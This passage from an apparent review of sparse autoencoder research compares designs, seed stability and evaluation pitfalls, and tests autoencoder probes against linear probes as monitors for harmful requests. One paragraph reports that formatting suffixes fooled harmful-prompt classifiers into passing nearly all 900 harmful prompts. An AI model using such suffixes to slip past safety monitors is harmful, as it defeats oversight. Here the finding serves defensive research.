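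They also tested whether better reconstructions made the latents harder to interpret. A researcher scored 100 latents without knowing which design each came from, and the scores showed no discernible difference between designs. An automated test of 200 to 250 latents from each of four training runs gave the same result. However, with 100 active latents per token, TopK produced dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely meaningless. With 20 active latents per token, the most frequently active latents were no harder to interpret than usual.

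Anthropic's blind test went well beyond OpenAI's earlier comparison of TopK and standard autoencoders, which was limited and used simple text patterns. OpenAI found that the patterns for TopK latents missed fewer of the latents' activations and were only slightly less precise.

### JumpReLU

OpenAI listed as a limitation that TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens presumably carry more information than others. If the encoder computes the values 3.0, 2.5, 1.1 and 0.2, TopK with k = 2 discards the 1.1, even if it represents something real.

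In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own threshold, which the autoencoder learns during training. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and everything below it becomes zero. With thresholds of 0.5, the encoder would keep three values from this example and two from the earlier one. The penalty is now the number of active latents itself:

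L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

A small change in a threshold usually leaves the count for a single activation unchanged, but the average over many activations changes more smoothly. Raising a threshold slightly switches off a latent on the few activations where its value was just above the threshold. The team estimated this effect from the values in a narrow window around each threshold, and used the estimate to adjust the thresholds during training.

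JumpReLU was close to existing work, and several groups were probably only months apart. The gated paper had pointed out in April that a gated encoder with shared directions is mathematically the same as one with thresholds, though the two are trained differently. Glen Taggart had published ProLU, an autoencoder that learned its thresholds by a different method and didn't perform as well in OpenAI's tests. Gao and colleagues had tried replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training.

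Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with the gated and TopK designs on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU reconstructed the model's activations more accurately than the gated design and at least as accurately as TopK. Five human raters judged 405 latents from 81 autoencoders and found the three designs' latents similarly easy to interpret. Gemini Flash, a Google model, predicted the activity of 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. On average, its predictions were slightly better for JumpReLU than for the gated design, and slightly better still for TopK. An untrained autoencoder with random weights scored much worse but still above zero, so a positive score on this automated test doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned anything.

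The JumpReLU paper called its method "a mild improvement", which is a fair description, and a company already using TopK would have had little reason to switch. The paper also asked others to replicate the results on other families of models, since it reported tests on only one family.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind then used JumpReLU for a project neither of the other companies had tried. In August 2024, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released autoencoders for three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for a few layers of the 27B model (the names give the approximate number of parameters, in billions). The main release contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents, although many of the latents probably overlap. Including versions with different levels of sparsity, there were more than 2,000 autoencoders.

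Anthropic and OpenAI had each concentrated on a single layer of a closed model. Researchers need autoencoders at many layers to trace how a model gets from question to answer, and those outside the labs also need a model they can download. Lieberum and colleagues hoped to spare academic groups the cost of training these autoencoders, which most could not afford.

The team reported the project's use of computing resources in unusual detail. The project used more than 20 percent as much computing power as the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or more than 20 million gigabytes, because it wanted to train many autoencoders on them with different settings. It estimated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than computing them once more. Training a single autoencoder without delays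 required reading more than a gibibyte of data every second, so the team built a system of servers that let several training runs share each read.

### What the companies repeated and what they added

By then the three companies had duplicated a good deal of engineering. Each had built its own pipeline for training autoencoders and supplying them with enormous numbers of activations. Only Google DeepMind described its storage at length, but OpenAI's team thanked a colleague in its paper for improving its activation loading. Each company also had software for labelling latents automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI both studied how reconstruction error falls as an autoencoder grows and trains for longer.

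| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | L1 penalty, later JumpReLU | Gated, then JumpReLU | TopK |
| Main effort in 2024 | Up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet | More than 400 autoencoders on Gemma 2 | 16 million latents on GPT-4 |
| Automated labelling or rating | Clerp (in-house software), Claude 3 Opus | Gemini models | Short text patterns |
| Published | Recipes, examples of latents | All autoencoder weights | Code, GPT-2 small autoencoders, viewer for GPT-4 latents |

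Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have avoided repeating the training, because each was studying a closed model. They had less excuse for writing separate labelling software, since a program that reads text and predicts numbers can work with any company's latents. The cost of the repetition can't be calculated, because OpenAI reported the number of tokens it trained on but not what the training cost, and Anthropic didn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham's team and others outside the companies also did some of the same work on small models, at much lower cost.

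Each company also did work that the other two did not. Anthropic was the first of the three to publish readable latents from a large commercial model, and it ran the most useful comparison of other companies' designs. OpenAI showed how to keep most latents alive in a very large autoencoder and exposed weaknesses in the usual measures. Google DeepMind produced the gated design, JumpReLU and the only comprehensive set of autoencoders that outsiders could download. If only one company had worked on the problem, some of this would probably have appeared later or not at all. Anthropic, for example, had known about shrinkage for months without publishing a satisfactory solution.

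Even the two studies of scale differed in method. OpenAI began with the method in Anthropic's April notes, which was to find the lowest error achievable with a given amount of computing power. Gao and colleagues called this "arguably unprincipled", because a larger autoencoder can reach a lower error without finding better latents. They therefore also trained autoencoders until further training brought no improvement, and found that larger language models needed larger autoencoders to achieve the same error.

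### What passed between them

Ideas spread quickly because all three companies published. Google DeepMind, for example, tested and modified Anthropic's ghost grads. OpenAI used a variant of ghost grads in its TopK autoencoders, and Google DeepMind then used OpenAI's variant when it trained TopK autoencoders to compare with JumpReLU.

Google DeepMind also changed the measure it reported. Its gated paper in April gave the percentage of performance recovered, a scale that OpenAI criticised in June. Its JumpReLU paper in July instead gave the raw increase in the model's prediction error. The JumpReLU paper doesn't explain the change, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's criticism was the reason.

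In February 2024, Anthropic tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which rises steeply from zero and then levels off, so a very strong latent is penalised only slightly more than a moderately strong one. The autoencoders' reconstructions improved, but the latents were harder to read and some were active very often, so Anthropic dropped the idea. When it tested OpenAI's TopK design in June, it found that frequently active latents could be readable if few latents were active at a time, and concluded that the tanh penalty "may not have been as pathological as previously thought". In January 2025, Anthropic published a new recipe that combined Google DeepMind's thresholds with a tanh penalty. The sequence suggests that the June result led Anthropic back to the tanh penalty, though Anthropic doesn't say so. If it did, a competitor's work helped Anthropic return to an idea it had dropped too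 early.

Google DeepMind's JumpReLU paper thanks Tom Conerly, a researcher at Anthropic, and Tom McGrath for pointing out errors in an earlier version of the appendix that gives pseudocode for the method. Conerly later co-wrote the Anthropic recipe that adopted JumpReLU. Errors in pseudocode can easily go unnoticed until somebody tries to use it, which is a practical reason to have a second team rebuild a method.

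### How independent the programmes were

The three companies ran their programmes fairly independently, with different staff, language models and, as far as the papers show, code. A bug in one company's training software could not have produced readable latents at the other two. It's therefore reasonable to be confident that sparse autoencoders can extract many readable latents from large models built by different companies.

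The three teams' ideas were much less independent. All three started from Bricken and colleagues' approach and assumed that a model represents most concepts as directions in its activations. OpenAI's team thanked Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for comments on a draft of its paper. It also thanked Chris Olah and Adly Templeton of Anthropic, and Neel Nanda and Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind, for discussions, so competitors' staff had some influence on the paper before it appeared.

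The programmes also shared some people. Hoagy Cunningham had moved to Anthropic by May 2024, when he co-wrote its Claude 3 Sonnet paper, and he co-wrote its comparison of the gated and TopK designs the next month. His original team and Anthropic therefore stopped being independent sources of evidence quite early. Google's later Gemma Scope 2 lists a McDougall as first author, apparently the Callum McDougall who co-wrote Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper.

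The companies' reliance on similar measures is a bigger worry. Each judged a design by comparing the number of active latents with the quality of the reconstruction. To judge readability, they mostly looked at the texts on which a latent fired, or asked a language model to predict its activity, as OpenAI had done in 2023. They used different models as judges, which gives some protection against errors specific to one model. But if a latent can look readable without corresponding to anything the language model uses, all three companies would have made the same mistake. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that there was "no consensus" on a reliable measure of quality. The companies also did not check whether their dictionaries matched. This would have been difficult across different models, and even two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds can learn partly different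 latents.

The agreement between the companies is therefore good evidence about the training method but weaker evidence about what the latents mean. Anthropic's researchers made the same distinction in June 2024, when they wrote that the existing tests did not "get to the heart" of what they cared about. They wanted to know whether autoencoders would help people find faults in a model, control it or make it more robust.

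### After 2024

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have replaced Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have abandoned their original designs. Anthropic's 2025 recipe also includes a small penalty on latents that do not activate, which it found "extremely helpful" against dead latents. Researchers have since used JumpReLU in transcoders, which are related tools that predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations.

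Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025 after disappointing tests against simpler methods, but Google still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a set of autoencoders and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Other researchers can use Gemma Scope 2 without repeating the training, as was done for that paper, so the largest investment in the three programmes has also done the most to reduce duplication elsewhere.

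Work on the method continues. In June 2026, Anthropic published a note from its fellowship programme on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders that described the standard version as valuable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites work that uses autoencoders to remove knowledge from models, strengthen refusals and improve document retrieval. It also cites proposals for further designs, including one from 2026 that begins with the limits of existing ones.

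## Whether matching dictionaries confirm each other

Suppose OpenAI had found a latent in GPT-4 that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, as Anthropic did in Claude 3 Sonnet. This would have shown that a sparse autoencoder can extract a readable latent for a landmark from a second large model, which would replicate the phenomenon but not Anthropic's particular feature. The two latents are directions in different models' activations, whose coordinates don't correspond, so nobody can measure the angle between them. Nor does anyone have a list of the features that either model really uses to check the latents against.

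Replicating a feature would mean showing that someone else can find the same unit. The easiest test is to retrain the autoencoder with the same language model, data and training recipe, changing only the random seed. If an autoencoder finds the model's own units, a second run should find them too. A competitor's dictionary for another model can hardly confirm a company's dictionary if the company gets a different one each time it retrains.

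### The same model with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test at the research group EleutherAI. They first had to match up the latents, which have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one run with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average similarity.

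They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

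Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their latents. Two with 32,768 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia model, and about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it. The effect of adding latents is discouraging because Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, though extrapolating that far is uncertain.

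Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description scored 0.865 out of 1 at recognising the texts that activated the latent. Its assigned partner in the other run fired on fragments of longer words. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some latents with good descriptions did not recur.

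Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope. Other researchers therefore can't use the collection to find out how much a different seed would have changed the autoencoders.

### Why TopK was less stable

Earlier studies, which used smaller autoencoders with the original L1 penalty, had found that autoencoders trained with different seeds shared more than 90 percent of their latents on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that L1 and gated autoencoders overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones, even with similar numbers of active latents. They attributed seed dependence in general to the many solutions that training can reach, which doesn't explain why TopK autoencoders overlap less.

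In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared more designs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95 percent of other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 percent. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

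| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens gave almost the same results as TopK, so Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the fixed limit itself is the main cause. Raising the limit from 32 to 80 active latents made the problem worse, probably because TopK does not distinguish between sets of latents that reconstruct an activation equally well, and a higher limit allows more such sets. The L1 penalty is lower for the set with the smaller total strength, so separate runs should be more likely to settle on the same one.

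TopK and JumpReLU were improvements by the three companies' main measures, which did not include reproducibility across seeds. In this experiment, both were less reproducible than the design they replaced.

### What the unstable latents contain

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, varying only the seed. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs. This is much higher than the 42 percent for Pythia, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The GPT-2 autoencoders had half as many latents and were trained on a different kind of layer, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

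The researchers also switched off a random set of stable latents and compared the effect with switching off four times as many unstable ones, since unstable latents fired less often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents but only 11 percent of those of stable ones, which more often concerned phrases, grammar or broad groups of meanings.

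However, the unstable latents were not just noise. Individual latents rarely recurred, but the region of activation space they covered in one run closely matched the region they covered in another. They seem to behave like two pairs of arrows drawn on the same sheet of paper, which may all point in different directions but still lie on the same flat surface. The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data, in which autoencoders reliably found most of the features but kept choosing different directions for 20 features that all lay in one plane.

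This is a partial defence of sparse autoencoders, because two dictionaries can disagree about individual latents and still capture much of the same structure. But the shared region had an effective size of about 60 percent of the activation's dimensions, which is too large to reveal much about what any particular latent means. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not cover every unstable latent. More training did not eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

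Repeated runs can also improve the result. The team pooled the latents from several runs and used those most likely to recur to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary autoencoder and reconstructed activations almost as well. A company could do this with its own runs, but it couldn't pool its latents with a competitor's, because the two sets come from different models.

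### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) proposed replacing the encoder, which computes all the latents' strengths in one step. Their method, ConSDL, solves a small optimisation problem for each activation to find good strengths for the current dictionary, then adjusts the dictionary. It also corrects the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes and discourages latents that fire together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

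They tested it on two language models and two image models. Its dictionaries were 17.6 percent more consistent across seeds than the average of six existing designs, and the latents' strengths were 35.9 percent more consistent. The gains over the strongest existing design on each measure were only 1.9 and 13.3 percent. The method needs more computing power, and all four models were small, so nobody knows yet whether the gains would hold on a model like GPT-4.

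*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) proposes a method that takes less compute: penalising large weights in the autoencoder. On Pythia 70M, this raised the proportion of working latents that TopK autoencoders shared across three seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But in one typical setting it also cut the number of working latents from 16,384 to 1,699. By that count, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the rise in the proportion. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a more suitable dictionary size.

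Even a perfectly consistent method might not find the units the model itself uses. In an image model, Choi and colleagues found five ConSDL latents that resembled a single "beer bottle" latent from an L1 autoencoder but responded to different details, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A larger ConSDL dictionary also split a "golden retriever" latent from a smaller one into six, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Each of these dictionaries might recur reliably with new seeds, but that wouldn't settle whether the model itself uses a unit for beer bottles or separate units for details such as bottle necks.

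### Measures that random models can pass

Seed tests compare one autoencoder with another of the same kind. A separate worry is that the readability scores all three companies relied on would look good even if there were nothing to find, as with the faulty measure in the earlier worked example.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies should contain no learned concepts. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then judged from each description whether highlighted words in a passage were the ones that activated the latent.

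For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. A further control gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, and scores fell to roughly chance. The likely explanation is that text is already sparse. Any given word is rare, and a random network that represents it the same way each time produces a pattern that an autoencoder can find and a language model can easily describe.

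Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison on their single-layer model in 2023, and their score did distinguish the trained language model from a randomised one. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smaller models. The check was therefore much less informative on larger models, which the companies studied next. Google DeepMind's 2024 test addressed a different question because it randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model.

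These results don't show that the companies' latents were meaningless. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while those from random models mostly responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture learned features that the average scores miss. A random network would also have no obvious way to connect pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge with mentions of it, as Anthropic's latent did.

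Seed tests also detect a difference that readability scores miss, which is a good reason to report both. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a randomised copy, the copy had almost no stable latents, although the descriptions of its latents could still score highly.

### Known answers and partly random autoencoders

Because no list of the true features in a real model's activations exists, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Each activation had 100 entries and contained about 20 of the features. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 latents, about 20 of which were active at a time.

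When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but the other three designs, including JumpReLU, recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, chiefly the most common ones. Yet all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, so they would have seemed equally good to anyone who looked only at the reconstruction.

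The low figures depend on the artificial data. Choi and colleagues used longer activations and found that both L1 and TopK autoencoders recovered about 3,000 equally common features almost perfectly. With about 12,000 features, both did badly, and TopK did worse than L1. Nobody knows which of these settings is most like a real language model. Across their artificial tests, methods that agreed more between seeds also tended to recover more of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. When the true dictionary is unknown, seed agreement is therefore useful evidence, though not proof, that a method has recovered it well.

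Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the decoder directions, another fixed the encoder directions, and a third let the decoder directions move only slightly, keeping each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder of the third kind scored 0.88 for readability, compared with 0.90 for its fully trained equivalent. It also did about as well on a test of editing one fact about a subject without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

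The "random baseline" autoencoders were only partly random. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Even in the third version, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a substantial learned component, with a relative length of 0.6. The fully trained autoencoders also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons on editing facts and on identifying concepts from single latents. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of the method itself. That seems right, because a test on which a partly frozen autoencoder does nearly as well as a fully trained one can't show that the trained directions are ones the model uses.

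### Comparing different models

Researchers can compare dictionaries from different models indirectly, by checking whether latents fire on the same words. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) gave two models the same text and paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They then asked whether the paired latents were arranged similarly in both dictionaries. For example, if the latents for "king" and "queen" lie close together in one dictionary, the matching latents should also lie close together in the other.

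Their main measure is the average correlation between the combinations of directions in the two dictionaries that line up best. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired latents at random. For later layers of two versions of Llama 3, it was 0.3. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195 for the same Gemma layers, though still far above chance.

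Those scores describe only part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped latents that responded mainly to things like punctuation, pairs whose strongest examples shared no words, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20 percent of the pairs, and only 7 percent for Llama. The models were also closely related and split text into tokens in the same way. The study is fairly good evidence that related models arrange some concepts similarly, but it can't show that most latents have a counterpart. An outsider couldn't repeat the study on Claude and GPT-4.

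### What the companies' agreement supported

All three programmes extracted large numbers of readable directions from large language models, so they did replicate that result. But the experiments on random models show that readability alone is weaker evidence of learned concepts than it seemed in 2024.

Matching dictionaries provide very little support for the stronger claim that the directions they share are the units with which a model computes. Later experiments suggest that many of a company's latents would not have recurred even if it had retrained its own dictionary with a new seed. This matters for safety because some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none was dangerous. If a latent for deception is missing from one dictionary, a run with another seed might still find it.

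Most of the evidence on this question came from universities and small groups working on open models. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor to train each autoencoder. Anthropic or OpenAI could have run a seed test on its own model by training one more autoencoder with the same code. A second full-size autoencoder would have doubled the compute used for that run but taken little of the researchers' time, and they could have started with a smaller one to use less compute.

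## Several groups test sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

On the day Anthropic published its Claude 3 Sonnet paper in May 2024, an outside safety researcher complained that the company had again shown striking examples without testing whether sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods on a practical task. The researcher wanted an experiment that started with a list of changes to make to a model, then compared autoencoders with established ways of making them, such as further training. Others thought the criticism was too harsh, because it was useful to know that the method worked on a large model at all.

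Between October 2024 and March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Apollo Research and Google DeepMind published comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoders in some conditions. The other groups mostly found that simpler methods did better.

### Detecting harmful requests

In a March 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they ought to make something new possible already. The team looked for a task that other people cared about, that had an objective measure of success, and on which autoencoders seemed likely to do well. They chose detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The label depended on the user's intent,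 so a request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak, a wording that gets round a model's refusals, had led the model to comply.

The team expected autoencoders to have an advantage on out-of-distribution data, which here means requests that differ from the training data. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can easily learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that match the labels only by accident. For instance, if most of the harmful examples in the training data end with a bracket, the probe may learn to detect brackets. A sparse probe uses only a few latents, so it should be less likely to learn such patterns and should work better on unfamiliar requests.

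The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The out-of-distribution data came from different collections, including one of innocent prompts that models often refuse. The team used four jailbreaks in training and kept two others for the test. It also created harmless requests that looked harmful by taking a dangerous question and adding an instruction, such as to count its words instead of answering it. The test used new instructions, such as to put the question in capitals. The final dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 for choosing settings and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

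The team measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones scores of 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks five of the six possible pairs of harmful and harmless requests correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

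AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it is a weaker guide to how a monitor would perform in use. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every harmful request it receives.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latents did worse. Probes with at least five latents were almost perfect in distribution, but their performance fell more out of distribution than the linear probe's did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

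Smith and colleagues at first suspected that they had used the wrong autoencoders. The original Gemma Scope release included some for the chat model, but Google DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. The team therefore trained them further on conversations, which considerably improved the best single latents, but these still did worse than the linear probe. Part of the remaining gap came from information that the autoencoders had lost. A linear probe trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, did about 0.04 worse out of distribution, even with the improved autoencoders, but only about 0.002 worse on in-distribution test data.

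The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the team had used one to find misleading clues in the data. In an early version, one of the most useful latents responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, so only harmless examples were questions. The team removed this clue and several others before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the same clues and generalised less well.

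Smith and colleagues later became unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the linear probe. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe could be combining many weaker signals that no small set of latents contains. Or the model may represent it as a single concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. Only the second explanation would be a fault in the autoencoder, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between them. It did show that linear probes might already work as monitors for harmful requests that need little compute, which the team hadn't expected.

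### Why Anthropic got a different answer

Five months earlier, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had studied a similar problem in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise dangerous prompts about biological weapons, using an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and added biology text to the autoencoders' training data. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

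Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder classifiers matched or slightly outperformed probes on raw activations when a language model had written the prompts. On the human dataset, the raw-activation probes did slightly better. The autoencoder classifiers had their largest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of characters, where they scored 0.96 and the raw-activation probes scored 0.90. Bricken and colleagues still recommended considering raw activations wherever accuracy mattered more than the specific benefits of latents, because autoencoders add considerable complexity.

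The advantage on the synthetic prompts depended on how Bricken and colleagues combined information from different parts of a prompt. A model computes a separate activation for each token, and many probes use only the last one. The researchers instead used max-pooling, which records the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the prompt. If a user mentions a pathogen in the first sentence and asks about spraying it in the fifth, max-pooling keeps both clues even if the final activation has lost one.

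Max-pooling suits latents better than raw activations. A latent may stand for one thing, so its highest value can show whether that thing appeared in the text. A single number in a raw activation usually doesn't stand for one thing. If one token has the activation (3, 0) and another has (0, 3), max-pooling gives (3, 3), which might represent something that neither token did. Poor pooling can therefore make a raw-activation probe look weak.

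Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this explanation on many datasets. When both sides used only the last token, the autoencoder probe beat its competitors 2.2 percent of the time. With max-pooled latents, it won 19.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave raw activations a better way of combining tokens, in which the probe learns which tokens to pay attention to. It calculates

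score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + … + aₜ(xₜ · v)

where x₁ to xₜ are the activations of the t tokens, and v is a list of weights like the one in an ordinary linear probe. The numbers a₁ to aₜ add up to 1 and determine how much each token counts. The probe computes them from a second learned list, q, making each aᵢ proportional to e^(xᵢ · q). With this option available, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent.

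Bricken and colleagues had suggested that this kind of pooling might help both latents and raw activations, but they had not tested this. The MIT team did, and showed that much of the latents' apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

The study by Kantamneni and colleagues was less successful as a direct replication. Anthropic had not released its dataset, so they couldn't rule out that it was one of the few on which autoencoders outperform simpler methods. They also did not explain Anthropic's result on translated text. In their own data, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations of the prompts, where it did not fire on the phrase. But this was a single latent from a general-purpose autoencoder, while Anthropic's classifier could combine many latents and used an autoencoder with extra biology training.

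The tasks also differed. Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling helped their autoencoder probes only a little. They thought the model might gather information about harmful intent at the token that marks the end of the user's message, so a probe there misses little. Clues about biological misuse may be more scattered. Someone who read only Anthropic's note might reasonably have built a monitor from latents, while someone who read only the DeepMind study might have concluded that pooling hardly matters.

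### More than one hundred datasets

A single task can happen to suit one method, so the MIT team assembled 113 datasets. The tasks for the probes included deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether an athlete played basketball and whether a sentence was grammatical. The team wanted to know whether adding autoencoders would help a researcher who already had several ordinary methods.

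If researchers try dozens of autoencoders and report the one that does best on the test data, they will probably find an advantage even if none exists. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing a method on separate validation data before looking at its test score. They did this once with only ordinary methods, including linear probes and small neural networks, and once with autoencoder probes added. This led them to choose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding autoencoders slightly lowered the average test score.

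This result wasn't surprising with plenty of balanced data, so the team also tried smaller training sets, down to two examples, and sets in which one of the two classes was rare. Neither change gave autoencoders an average advantage. Autoencoders also did no better in direct comparisons when the team flipped up to half of the training labels at random, or when it tested the probes on altered or translated text.

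Sparse autoencoders did help find errors in the data. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including some labelled as correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. The team later found that an ordinary probe also exposed the bad labels, although the latent did better than the probe on the mislabelled examples. In another dataset, a latent revealed that text written by an AI was more likely to end with a full stop. An ordinary probe showed the same pattern once the team had run it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at where it responded most strongly.

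Anthropic's biology study included a stronger example. One latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with italic headings, and the classifier had learned to treat this as a sign of harmlessness. Bricken and colleagues wrote three suffixes that activated the latent and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. The classifiers judged nearly all 900 resulting prompts harmless, whether they used latents or raw activations. Suffixes found by examining raw activations, mostly polite phrases such as thanks for the user's help, were much less effective. The baseline was fairly simple, but the latent pointed to a weakness in both kinds of classifier.

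Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, including TopK and Google DeepMind's gated and JumpReLU autoencoders. Newer designs seemed to give slightly better probes in ordinary conditions, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In this test, the companies' progress on reconstruction in 2024 made little or no difference to how useful the autoencoders were for probing.

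### Changing what a model writes

Autoencoders might still be better for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it generates text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. They took the concepts from public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly matched it.

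A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was their harmonic mean, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 would receive 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the final score zero, so a model cannot score well by writing about the Golden Gate Bridge when the user has asked for a recipe.

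The researchers also tested detection, with AUROC as the measure. The table gives average results for the main methods.

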